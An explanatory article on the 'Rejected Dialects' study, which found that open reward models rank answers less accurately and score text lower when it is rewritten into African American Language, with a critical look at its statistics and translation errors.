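# Bias Against African American Language in Reward Models: The "Rejected Dialects" Study

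## What did the study test, and how?

A reward model is a program that gives an answer a numerical score, and developers use these scores to train chatbots on human preferences. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open reward models on African American Language (AAL), the rule-governed variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. When the researchers rewrote text in AAL, the models ranked answers less accurately and gave the rewritten text lower scores. The models also favoured mainstream English answers, even to prompts in AAL. On AAL that people had written or spoken themselves, some models scored the AAL version above its mainstream counterpart and others scored it below.

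Mire and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University and the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon published the paper in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The study uses a translation tool and a collection of AAL texts that one of them, Nicholas Deas, had earlier helped create.

### How a reward model learns to score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers collect comparisons instead. A labeller sees a prompt and two candidate answers, or completions, and picks one. The result is a preference pair: one prompt, one chosen completion and one rejected completion. Developers then copy a language model, swap the layers that predict the next word for a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the copy until chosen completions tend to get the higher number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024),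 in *RewardBench*, give the standard link between scores and choices, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

P(chosen preferred) = sigmoid(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt, r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Two completions with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the labeller's choice. A one-point lead raises a completion's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. For each pair, training aims to reduce log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))), which is large when the rejected completion is ahead and close to zero when the chosen one is well ahead.

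The formula uses only the difference between two scores. A score therefore has no natural unit or zero point, and a 4.2 from one reward model cannot be compared with a 4.2 from another. The formula also does not include the labeller's reasons for choosing an answer. If labellers tend to pass over answers that sound a certain way, a model can learn that habit as easily as it learns their preference for correct answers.

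Reward models matter because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, which is close to dialect.

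A reward model ranks text by scoring it. Chatbot users never see these scores, so a low score for an AAL sentence affects them only if it changes what a chatbot learns to write. Mire and colleagues measured the scores but did not train a chatbot on them.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), they train the language model itself on the preference pairs and keep an unchanged reference model for comparison. The pair of models still yields a score:

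r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model assigns to completion y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two completions for the same prompt, and the completion with the larger log ratio gets the higher reward.

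The score measures how a completion's probability changed between the reference model and the trained one. If the trained model doubles completion A's probability relative to the reference model and halves completion B's, A scores higher, even if A was very unlikely under both models. An AAL sentence that is equally improbable under both models has a log ratio of zero, so rarity alone does not lower its score.

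### The two varieties of English

AAL has its own patterns of grammar and sound, and ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a guide from the University of Oregon, describes the differences from other varieties as systematic. Speakers can drop "is" and "are", as in "We better than before", but broadly only where mainstream English would allow a contraction. Nobody shortens "I know where he is" to "I know where he's", and AAL speakers keep the verb there too. In negative concord, two negative words express a single negation, as in "He don't have no camera". Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "she be working" means she usually works. Mainstream English needs an adverb such as "always" to express this.

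People on social media sometimes spell words the way they say them. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, found spellings such as "brotha", "dey" for "they" and "iont" for "I don't". Speakers use dialect features selectively. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) ran an automatic detector for five grammatical features over 100 turns of human conversation and found any of them in only 14 turns.

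Other papers refer to African American Language as African American English (AAE) or African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The comparison variety is usually called Standard American English, but Mire and colleagues call it White Mainstream English (WME). *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2023) uses that term for the "standard" English of American classrooms.

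Mire and colleagues use the name WME partly because their mainstream texts were either explicit translations into WME or texts that a dialect classifier rated as mostly white-aligned. They also wanted to draw attention to the racial hierarchy behind treating white Americans' speech as the neutral standard. They concede that no term is perfect, since white Americans do not form a single speech community and many other people speak and shape mainstream English.

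The researchers expected bias because earlier research had found toxicity classifiers more likely to flag AAL tweets as offensive, and labellers' attitudes can affect preference judgments as much as toxicity labels. Developers also publish little about who their labellers are.

### Building the translated texts

The main dataset began as RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs for testing reward models. Lambert and colleagues assembled its core of 2,985 items from existing collections and some new ones. The core has 358 ordinary chat items, 456 harder ones with subtle traps, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. The safety items include requests that a chatbot should refuse and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to "kill the lights".

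Mire and colleagues removed items containing code because a dialect rule that respells a programming keyword breaks the program, which would justify a lower score from a reward model. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check each item, which left 1,843. RewardBench's six programming subsets hold 984 items, so the filter must have removed at least 158 items from other subsets. Some were probably mathematics problems, since the instruction to GPT-4o listed the typesetting language LaTeX as an example of code.

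The labels on these items are only partly human preferences. In 290 of the 358 ordinary chat items, one completion comes from a strong model and the other from a weaker one, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, and the strong model's completion is labeled as better. The mathematics items pair a correct solution with a faulty one, and for dangerous requests the refusal is the chosen completion by design. Lambert and colleagues describe the pairs as human-verified, but a high score on RewardBench still measures agreement with its builders' idea of the better answer, not agreement with a panel of chatbot users, let alone users who speak AAL.

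RewardBench has no dialect labels, so the researchers used a classifier to check that its original text was WME. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had built the classifier from tweet locations and census data on the racial make-up of neighbourhoods. It gave the chosen completions an average score of 0.66 for white-aligned language and 0.06 for AAL.

The translation then ran in two stages, grammar first. Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *VALUE*, had turned linguists' descriptions of AAL into code that parses a sentence and applies a rule where the structure allows it. The rule for negative concord, for instance, changes "a camera" to "no camera" after a negated verb but leaves "the camera" alone, because the pattern requires an indefinite noun. Mire and colleagues applied ten of these rules:

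- dropping "is", "are" and other auxiliary verbs
- "done" for completed events and "been" for remote ones
- "it" or "dey" in place of "there" ("It's some milk in the fridge")
- "gonna" and "finna" for the future
- "got" in place of "have"
- verbs without the third-person ending ("She study linguistics")
- negative concord
- negative inversion ("Can't nobody hear you")
- possessives without the 's ("Rolanda bed")
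- relative clauses without "who" or "that"

The list does not include habitual "be", perhaps the best-known feature of AAL. For the validation, three AAL speakers from Atlanta's Black community judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs, and Ziems and colleagues counted how often a majority accepted a change as grammatical. Acceptance ranged from 91.4% for the "it" and "dey" rule to 97.9% for the dropped possessive.

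The second stage changed spelling with *PhonATe* (Deas, Grieser and colleagues, 2024), a tool with ten rules that respell words to match features of AAL pronunciation, so that "with" can become "wiff" and "remember" can become "rememba". AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the tool's output at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. They rated social media posts, which are much shorter than a typical chatbot answer.

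The opening of an answer to "What is identity theft?", one of the study's examples, shows what the stages do. Mire and colleagues print only the first and last versions, and the middle one comes from applying the grammar changes alone.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original WME | Identity theft is the … use of someone else's personal information, such as their name, date of birth |
| After the grammar rules | Identity theft the … use of someone else personal information, such as their name, date of birth |
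| After the spelling rules | Identity theft the … use of someone else personal information, such as dair name, date of buth |

The grammar rules removed "is" and the possessive ending, and the spelling rules produced "dair" and "buth". The same process turned the prompt into "What identity theft?" and the rejected completion, a needless refusal, into "Sorry, but I can't sist with that." The researchers kept the original labels, assuming after a limited check by eye that the better answer in WME is still the better answer in AAL. When they ran the dialect classifier again, it rated the translated texts closer to AAL than the originals, but still closer to white-aligned English than to AAL.

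### The human-written pairs

Because translation rules can produce errors, Mire and colleagues added 2,365 AAL texts produced by people, each with a WME version by a human translator. Of these, 2,019 are tweets from a 2020 dataset by Sophie Groenwold and colleagues. The other 346 come from Deas and colleagues (2023), who drew on social media, song lyrics, focus groups and interviews. These texts were translated from AAL into WME, the reverse of the RewardBench translations.

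The tweets and transcribed speech were more natural than the translated texts but less suited to reward models. A tweet doesn't answer a prompt, and nobody had marked one text in each pair as the better answer, so the researchers could not compute ranking accuracy from them. They gave the models an empty prompt and entered the tweet or transcribed speech as the completion. Reward models train on answers to questions, and Mire and colleagues list the unknown effect of an empty prompt among the study's limitations. This uncertainty is also why they used the translated texts for most of their experiments.

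### The 17 models and the three questions

The researchers picked models that scored relatively well on RewardBench at the time and tried to vary their size, training data and type. The models range from 1.7 billion to 19.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Twelve are classifiers, which are ordinary reward models that output a single number, and five are DPO models.

Many of the 17 models are related. Six descend from versions of Mistral 7B and four from Llama 3 8B, and several were trained on the same public preference datasets. For the 13 models with public training data, Mire and colleagues ran samples of that data through the dialect classifier and got average AAL scores between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts. The models are also old now. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) tested newer reward models and found dialect bias in most of them,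 though its direction varied by task.

Each of the three research questions required a different comparison.

| Question | What the researchers compared | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Are reward models worse at predicting preferences in AAL? | A WME prompt with two WME completions, against the same item entirely in AAL | Ranking accuracy |
| Do they score WME text above AAL text? | The WME and AAL versions of the same text, both for the translated texts and for the human-written pairs | Cohen's d |
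| Do they favour mirroring, that is, answering in the dialect of the prompt? | An AAL completion against a WME completion, first for an AAL prompt and then for a WME prompt | Cohen's d |

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen completion gets the higher score. Cohen's d is the average difference between two sets of scores divided by a standard deviation, which allows comparison between models that score on different scales. For the second question, the researchers also checked whether texts that the dialect classifier rated higher for AAL got lower scores.

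The first two questions can have opposite answers for the same model. If a reward model subtracted one point from every AAL text, both completions in an AAL pair would lose the point, so their order and the model's ranking accuracy would stay the same. The second experiment would detect the penalty. Conversely, a model could give AAL and WME texts the same average score and still fail to score the better AAL answer higher.

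For the translated texts in the second experiment, the written description does not specify the prompt's dialect. The prompt most likely switched dialect together with the completion, because the effect sizes match neither of the comparisons in the third experiment, where the prompt stays the same. Scores from different prompts are not necessarily comparable, because training compares completions only within a single prompt. In a DPO model, the Z(x) term also no longer cancels when the prompts differ. Two prompts that differ only in dialect may well have similar baselines, but the method does not guarantee it. The third experiment avoids this problem because both completions answer the same prompt.

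## How large were the effects?

On the RewardBench items, all 17 models ranked answers less accurately in AAL than in WME, and all 17 gave WME text a higher average score. The effect sizes varied considerably, and a model with a large effect in one experiment often had a small one in another. The table shows five of the models. Matter and SOLAR are DPO models, and the other three are ordinary reward models. A positive d means WME text scored higher.

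| Model | Accuracy on WME | Change in AAL (points) | d, translated texts | d, human-written pairs | d after AAL prompts | d after WME prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 82% | −7 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 80% | −4 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 79% | −2 (not significant) | 1.03 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Matter-0.1-7B | 71% | −1 (not significant) | 0.57 | −0.44 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
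| SOLAR-10.7B | 74% | −5 | 0.47 | −0.65 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy averaged about 78% on the WME items and 74% on the same items in AAL. The abstract gives this drop as "-4%", meaning percentage points. Over 1,843 items, four points is about 74 more wrong rankings. Losses ranged from one to seven points.

Accuracy varied far more between models than between dialects. The most accurate model, internlm2-20b-reward, ranked 89% of the WME items and about 85% of the AAL items correctly. Its accuracy on AAL was still higher than that of 15 of the other 16 models on WME. But its error rate was about a third higher on AAL than on WME, rising from 11% to about 15%.

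The loss of accuracy was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. Mire and colleagues used McNemar's test, which suits a design where the same items appear in both dialects. The test counts only the items that a model ranked correctly in one dialect but not the other. Of these, b items went from right to wrong and c items went from wrong to right. If dialect made no difference, b and c would be roughly equal, and the statistic (b − c)²/(b + c) would stay below 3.84 about 95% of the time.

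The paper reports only the net change, so the splits in this example are invented. A two-point loss is a net loss of 37 items. If 60 items went from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right, the statistic is 16.5, far more than chance would plausibly produce. If 250 went from right to wrong and 213 from wrong to right, the net loss is again 37, but the statistic is only 3.0. Such differences in the split, together with rounding, may explain why a two-point loss was significant for one model and not for three others.

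Seventeen tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce nearly one false positive on average even if dialect had no effect. Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. It sorts the 17 p-values (a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if dialect made no difference) and compares the smallest with 0.05/17, the next with 0.05/16, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The five models that missed the threshold also lost accuracy, but the 17 losses are not independent evidence, because several models share a base model or training data and all of them ranked the same items.

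Mire and colleagues print eight items that a model ranked correctly in WME but incorrectly in AAL. One has the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" In RewardBench, the chosen completion is a polite refusal and the rejected one is "1234". The Matter model scored the refusal higher in WME. In the AAL version, the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the refusal included the phrase "deh owner of deh device". The model scored "1234" higher in that version.

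Matter scored a bad answer above a refusal, both taken from the benchmark, which is a serious error for a model meant to tell good answers from bad. The paper wrongly describes this as the model leaking private information. Matter did not write "1234" and had no access to anybody's PIN. It also lost only one point of accuracy overall, so the paper's most striking example comes from one of its two least affected models.

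Some of the other examples are worse. Tulu-v2.5-13B, which lost seven points of accuracy, gave a higher score to instructions for killing a person than to a refusal. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B gave a higher score to a curt refusal than to a more sympathetic answer when someone asked where to euthanize a sick dog. These examples were hand-picked, and the paper does not break down the accuracy loss by category. They show that the models misjudged some safety items, but not whether accuracy fell more on safety items than on ordinary chat or mathematics.

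Mire and colleagues partly attribute the lost accuracy to the scarcity of AAL in preference data. Their figures cannot test this well, because the training datasets' average AAL scores differ too little between models to show whether those trained on more AAL lost less accuracy.

### Scores for the same text in two dialects

On the translated texts, d ranged from 0.44 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat to 1.03 for RM-Mistral-7B, with an average of 0.68. A common rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. By that rule four of the effects are large, nine are medium and four fall just short of medium. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and describes a more intuitive measure, the share of pairs in which one score beats the other. For paired scores that vary in a roughly normal way, the formula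 is:

share of pairs won by WME = Φ(average difference / standard deviation of the differences)

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below z. If d in the paper is the ratio inside the brackets, the WME version scores higher in about 67% of pairs for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and about 85% for RM-Mistral-7B. The average d of 0.68 corresponds to about 75%, compared with 50% for a model with no preference. On that assumption, even RM-Mistral-7B scored the AAL version higher in roughly one pair out of seven.

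The conversion depends on which standard deviation the researchers used, and the paper does not specify it. In an example from Lakens, ten people rate two films, and the average difference is one point. Dividing by the standard deviation of the differences, 0.67, gives an effect size of 1.5, which means the better-liked film gets the higher rating 93% of the time. Dividing by the average standard deviation of the two sets of ratings gives 1.13 for the same data.

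If Mire and colleagues used that second divisor, the shares above are probably too low. When the two sets of scores have equal spread, the ratio to use in the formula is d/√(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between a text's WME score and its AAL score. A correlation of 0.9 would raise 67% and 85% to about 84% and 99%.

The significance results fit the lower figures better, though. If d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, the t statistic for the 2,365 human-written pairs is d × √2365, so an effect is significant at the 5% level above about 0.04. In the paper's results for those pairs, effects of 0.05 were significant and an effect of 0.03 was not.

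On the human-written pairs, by contrast, six models significantly favoured WME, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no significant preference. Most of these effects were small. Ten of the 17 lay between −0.2 and 0.2, and the average was −0.07. At the extremes, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored the WME version higher in about 63% of pairs, while SOLAR-10.7B scored the AAL version higher in about 74%. SOLAR had favoured WME in about 68% of the translated pairs. The three strongest preferences for AAL and the strongest preference for WME all came from DPO models. The two datasets differ in many ways besides dialect, so the contrast alone does not show which result is closer to the truth.

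Mire and colleagues also correlated the reward scores with the dialect classifier's AAL scores, but the paper contradicts itself on how to read the result. The main text says a negative correlation means that a model favours AAL, while the table caption says it indicates bias against AAL. The caption is right, since a negative correlation means that rewards fall as the AAL score rises. The main text itself later counts the negative correlations as evidence of bias against AAL.

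On the translated texts, 11 correlations were significantly negative, five were significantly positive and one was about zero. On the human-written pairs, nine correlations were negative and eight were positive, with values from −0.32 to 0.38. Mire and colleagues think the nine negative correlations partly bridge the gap between the two datasets.

The correlation is weak evidence because it held for only nine of 17 models and compares texts that differ in topic, length and quality as well as dialect. These differences can make it misleading. In both datasets, for example, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat gave the WME version of a text the higher score on average, yet its scores rose with the classifier's AAL score. The paired comparison deserves more weight because it holds the content of the text nearly constant.

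### Does the prompt's dialect matter?

All 17 models preferred the WME completion after both AAL and WME prompts, so none consistently favoured mirroring the prompt's dialect. The paper reports effects of −0.34 to −0.85 after AAL prompts and 0.39 to 0.96 after WME prompts.

The minus signs arise because the paper subtracts the score of the completion that doesn't match the prompt's dialect from the score of the one that does. A preference for WME is therefore negative after an AAL prompt and positive after a WME prompt. If positive means a preference for WME in both cases, the average is about 0.57 after AAL prompts and 0.62 after WME prompts, and most of the contrast that Mire and colleagues call "a stark difference in mirroring behavior" disappears. By the conversion used above, the WME completion scores higher about 71% of the time after AAL prompts and 73% after WME prompts.

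The scores can be split into a general preference for WME, g, and a bonus for matching the prompt's dialect, m. The two add after a WME prompt, so g + m = 0.62. After an AAL prompt the bonus subtracts from the general preference, so g − m = 0.57. Solving gives g ≈ 0.6 and m ≈ 0.03, which makes the general preference about twenty times as large as the matching bonus. This estimate is rough because the two averages use different standard deviations. The bonus may still be real, since 13 of the 17 models preferred WME slightly more strongly after WME prompts.

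The paper's conclusion that the models steer conversations toward WME therefore holds, but they favour WME answers to nearly the same degree whichever dialect the user writes in. This preference goes against the user's own dialect only when the user writes in AAL.

*The Dialect Tax* tested whether ten newer reward models score the same answer differently when the question is in AAL. It paired reasoning problems in each dialect with an identical correct answer. Eight of the ten models showed a significant difference, but the effects by task were no larger than 0.25. Scores were higher after WME questions for algorithm problems and higher after AAL questions for logic and planning. Mire and colleagues' mirroring experiment compares two answers to the same question, so it could not detect a shift that changed both scores by the same amount.

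### Lower scores and wrong rankings

The loss of accuracy does not follow from the preference for WME, since an equal penalty on every AAL text would leave the rankings unchanged. An uneven penalty can reverse them. Suppose a model scores the chosen completion 3.0 and the rejected one 2.2 in WME. If AAL costs the chosen completion 1.2 points and the rejected one only 0.2, the scores become 1.8 and 2.0 and the ranking is wrong. In general, if the chosen completion leads by G in WME and loses p points in AAL while the rejected one loses q, its new lead is:

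G − (p − q)

Only the difference between the penalties affects the ranking, so the measured loss must come from uneven scoring.

The PIN item is an extreme case of unevenness. The translation rules had nothing to change in "1234", so only the refusal was in AAL, and a general penalty for AAL could have reversed the ranking of the two completions by itself. The rejected completion contains no AAL features in three of the paper's eight examples, including the one about the sick dog. Where both completions changed, the unevenness could come from their length, how many rules applied to each, or how a model scores particular respelled words.

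Models with a stronger preference for WME did not tend to lose more accuracy. Across all 17 models, the correlation between the size of the accuracy loss and the size of d is about −0.2. For example, RM-Mistral-7B had the strongest preference for WME on the translated texts but lost only two points of accuracy. BTRM-Qwen2-7B lost seven points with one of the weaker preferences.

Random scoring errors could also cause a loss of accuracy this large, so the loss doesn't show that the models penalised the better answers more heavily. A model that ranks 78% of items correctly has many more correct rankings to lose than wrong ones to fix. If rewriting the text in AAL reversed a random 7% of its rankings, the model would lose about 5.5 points of accuracy and gain about 1.5, a net loss of four points, which is the same as the average in the study.

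## Is it the dialect or the altered text that lowers the scores?

The study's clearest results come from RewardBench items that a program rewrote into AAL. All 17 models lost accuracy and favoured WME on these items, while results on the human-written pairs were mixed. Some of the rewritten text is garbled, and a good reward model should give garbled text a lower score. The low scores are evidence of dialect bias only if the models reacted to the AAL itself rather than to translation errors.

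### Errors in the translated texts

Most of the eight items that Mire and colleagues print contain spellings that are hard to justify. In the answer about identity theft, criminals open "lans of credit" and commit "other tops of financial crimes", where the original had "lines" and "types". These respellings have some basis in speech, since many AAL speakers pronounce the vowel in "line" as a long "ah". But few readers would recognize "lans" as "lines", and "tops" is a different word. In other items, "manage any negative feelings" became "manned any negative feelings" and "That being said" became "That being sate".

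The spelling changes are also inconsistent. The identity theft answer has "dair name" near the start but "their credit score" near the end. The refusal "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" became "I can't sist with that" in this item but stayed the same in the item about the sick dog. One completion in a pair can therefore have more altered spellings than the other, and if it is penalized more for them, the ranking can reverse.

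In one arithmetic item, the prompt is "Divide 45 by 9", the chosen completion gives the result as 5, and the rejected completion is "22.5". The translation turned the chosen completion into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." Without "is", the 9 and the 5 stand side by side and the answer is hard to pick out. The rejected completion had no words to translate, so it was unchanged, and the model internlm2-1_8b-reward gave it the higher score. The study treats this as a failure on AAL, but the translated sentence could confuse a human reader too.

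These examples can't show how common such errors are, because Mire and colleagues chose them from cases where a model's ranking changed.

### How close are the translations to AAL?

The dialect classifier gives each text a probability for several varieties of English. Its average AAL scores differ greatly between the two datasets.

| Text | AAL score, WME version | AAL score, AAL version |
|---|---|---|
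| RewardBench prompts | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| RewardBench chosen completions | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| RewardBench rejected completions | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Human-written pairs | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The classifier gives the translated completions an AAL score of 0.10, compared with 0.39 for human-written AAL and 0.19 for the WME versions of the human-written pairs. This is partly because the classifier learned from the words in tweets. A tweet's topics and slang can raise its AAL score even after a translator has put it into WME, while a dropped "is" leaves no word for the classifier to count. The low score therefore doesn't prove that the translations are bad AAL.

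Translating the chosen completions into AAL lowered their white-aligned score by 0.07, while their AAL score rose by 0.04 and their score for a leftover category called "other" rose by 0.03. Nearly half of the shift therefore went to something the classifier did not recognise as AAL. In the human-written pairs, the AAL version's AAL score is 0.20 higher and its "other" score is only 0.01 higher.

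By this measure, the dialect difference is five times as large in the human-written pairs as in the translated completions. Yet the reward models strongly favoured WME only in the translated texts. This would make sense if translation errors caused much of the penalty, although the datasets also differ in topic and format.

Mire and colleagues defend the translations partly on the grounds that AAL speakers validated both tools. Acceptance rates above 90% are good for a single grammar change, but a chatbot's answer can contain many. If each change independently has a 95% chance of being acceptable, the chance that all the changes in an answer with ten are acceptable is only about 60%. The spelling tool was rated only middling for naturalness, and the study reports no AAL speakers' ratings of the finished RewardBench translations.

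The researchers also argue that the translations don't have to match natural AAL, as long as they are closer to it than the originals are. The classifier scores support the claim that they are closer, for both prompts and completions. But comparing two versions of a text measures the effect of every difference between them, including "tops" and "manned".

Mire and colleagues attribute the different result for the human-written pairs partly to unfamiliar material, since these pairs are mostly tweets and have no prompts. This is a good reason to distrust the exact effect sizes, but a weaker explanation for why so many models favoured AAL, because both versions of a tweet have the same topic and the same empty prompt.

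The direction of translation could also explain the results. In RewardBench the AAL version is the translation, while in the human-written pairs the WME version is. A model that penalised awkward translation in any dialect would therefore favour WME in the first dataset and AAL in the second. The preference for AAL would probably be weaker, since human translators introduce fewer strange errors than spelling rules do. The average effects of 0.68 and −0.07 fit this pattern, but nobody has tested this explanation.

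Some evidence that AAL tweets score lower comes from language models that are not reward models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets on traits from one to five. The models rated AAL tweets lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones. This makes a dialect penalty in reward models more plausible, but rating a tweet for a trait is a different task from judging an answer.

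### What happens when WME text is altered?

The study has no noise control, meaning a set of WME texts altered as heavily as the AAL texts but without dialect features. If the models' accuracy also fell by four points on these texts, the alterations alone could explain the loss.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough substitute. It altered RewardBench in ways that should not change which answer is better. In one test, a language model paraphrased the prompts and completions, with instructions to preserve their meaning and style. The researchers' own reward model, trained in the standard way, lost 5.0 points of accuracy on ordinary chat, 6.6 on harder chat and 11.8 on safety. It also lost 4.9 points on reasoning, although according to the paper's appendix the paraphrasing left out mathematics and code. Fluent rewording within WME can therefore lower accuracy by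 at least as much as the average loss on AAL.

The researchers also tested ten published reward models on text with typing errors. In four of these tests, they inserted, deleted or replaced one character in 30% of the words. Seven models lost 2 to 10 points of accuracy, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 lost 11 to 19, and QRM-Llama3.1-8B gained 4 to 6.

One of the ten, internlm2-20b-reward, is also among the 17 models in the AAL study. Its starting accuracy was almost the same in both papers, 88% and 89%, so its results can be compared more directly.

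| Change to the text | Accuracy lost by internlm2-20b-reward (points) |
|---|---|
| One word deleted from each text | 3 |
| AAL translation | 4 |
| One character deleted in 30% of words | 6 |
| One character replaced by a neighbouring key in 30% of words | 7 |
| One character inserted in 30% of words | 8 |
| Paraphrase | 8 |
| One character replaced by a random letter in 30% of words | 10 |
| Translation into Spanish and back, five times | 14 |

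A four-point loss is thus ordinary for altered text. But the typing tests were harsher than the AAL translation. In the identity theft answer, the spelling rules changed eight of roughly 80 words, or about 10%, and the grammar rules made three further changes. Typing errors in 10% of the words might cause a loss of less than four points, in which case AAL would be more harmful than an equal amount of noise, but the table doesn't show whether this is so.

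The comparison has other limits. The standard model is not one of the 17 reward models, and Wu and colleagues report its losses by category, whereas Mire and colleagues average over all items. The typing tests also left out mathematics problems, many of which probably remain in the AAL set. Finally, the comparison covers only ranking accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that alterations also changed the raw scores considerably, but they did not calculate a Cohen's d to compare with the average of 0.68 for AAL.

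### Reward models and AAL written by speakers

*The Dialect Tax* (August 2026) is the closest later test, and it doesn't use the spelling tool. Its reasoning problems come from ReDial, a benchmark that Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They hired 13 AAL speakers to rewrite 1,216 problems from seven existing test sets. The speakers edited one another's versions for naturalness, and other people checked that the rewrites kept the original numbers and conditions. *The Dialect Tax* corrected some remaining mistakes, removed duplicates and made the problems multiple-choice.

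The reward models scored the same correct answer after each version of a problem:

Δr = r(WME problem, correct answer) − r(AAL problem, correct answer)

A positive Δr means that the answer scored higher after the WME prompt.

| Task | Average Δr over ten models |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Of the eight models with a significant overall gap, five gave higher scores after WME prompts and three after AAL prompts. The pooled effects were small, but some models showed larger effects. Dividing the reported t statistic by √1200, since each model was tested on 1,200 problems, gives an effect size (d) of about 0.42 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The direction of the gap could depend on a model's earlier training. The research institute Ai2 built one reward model on a base version of Llama 8B, which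 averaged +0.41, and another on a version trained to follow instructions, which averaged −0.19.

These results are evidence against a fixed penalty for every AAL prompt. They do not repeat the most important comparison in the earlier study, because the reward models scored no AAL completions. A score gap between prompts does not train a chatbot to avoid AAL if it shifts the scores of all possible answers equally.

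*The Dialect Tax* also scored isolated tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. It used tokens that occurred only in the AAL texts, such as "lil", or only in the WME texts, such as "Calculate". Each token served as the answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word or subword. AAL tokens scored higher on average (d = 0.24), and the difference was in this direction for nine of the ten models.

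This is only weak evidence against a simple penalty on AAL words, because the tokens differ in meaning as well as dialect, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English. The test also provides little evidence about spellings such as "lans", which came from a different tool.

### Is AAL harder for language models than noise?

Two papers include the missing noise control, but for language models that solve problems, not for reward models. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to WME problems until their perplexity was similar to that of the AAL versions. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the words it reads. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it averaged 9.4 on the unaltered WME problems and 17.5 on the AAL ones. At similar perplexity, this model and Phi-3-Medium still solved fewer problems in AAL than in misspelled WME. The researchers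 report this result only for these two models, the larger of the three they tested.

*The Dialect Tax* compared AAL with several kinds of character noise and with machine translation into other languages. AAL lowered the accuracy of nine language models by an average of 3.09 points, and no other alteration lowered it by more than 1.23. The harshest noise, which deleted 15% of all characters, raised perplexity to about 2.1 times the WME level, compared with 1.65 times for AAL, but it lowered accuracy less.

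Unusual spellings could still lower the scores by breaking words into more tokens. To check this, "Rejected Dialects" fed both dialects to the models one character at a time. The accuracy gap between AAL and WME widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way words split into tokens does not explain the gap.

AAL did resemble noise by another measure. The paper used a similarity score to compare how training on different texts would change a model's parameters. An AAL problem and its WME version had an average similarity of 0.35, close to the 0.36 for a WME problem and the same problem with 15% of its characters deleted. Two unrelated WME problems scored 0.57. Training on a WME text may therefore teach a model little about handling the same content in AAL.

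Lin and colleagues also tested AAL made by grammar rules, and even the most heavily altered versions reduced accuracy less than the speakers' rewrites did. Testing only the rule-based versions would therefore have understated the problem for these language models. This gives some support to the grammar stage of the translations, but not to the spelling stage, which the test did not include. The speakers' rewrites may also differ from the originals in more than dialect. Lin and colleagues found that some of the errors in mathematics came from unclear references to quantities, which could make a problem harder in WME too.

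Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of individual grammar rules in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*. They changed only the questions in three multiple-choice test sets and left the spelling of other words alone. Three rules stood out: "it" in place of "there", "y'all" in place of "you", and dropping "is" or "are" before a noun. In the American dialects studied, including AAL, each rule alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the accuracy loss on the questions where it applied. The first and third rules are also among the ten that Mire and colleagues used.

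One of their examples is the question "Which fraction greater than 2 over 5?" GPT-4o-mini chose 4 over 10, which equals 2 over 5, but correctly chose 5 over 10 when the question included "is". The altered question has no strange spellings, so ordinary AAL grammar can be enough to change an answer.

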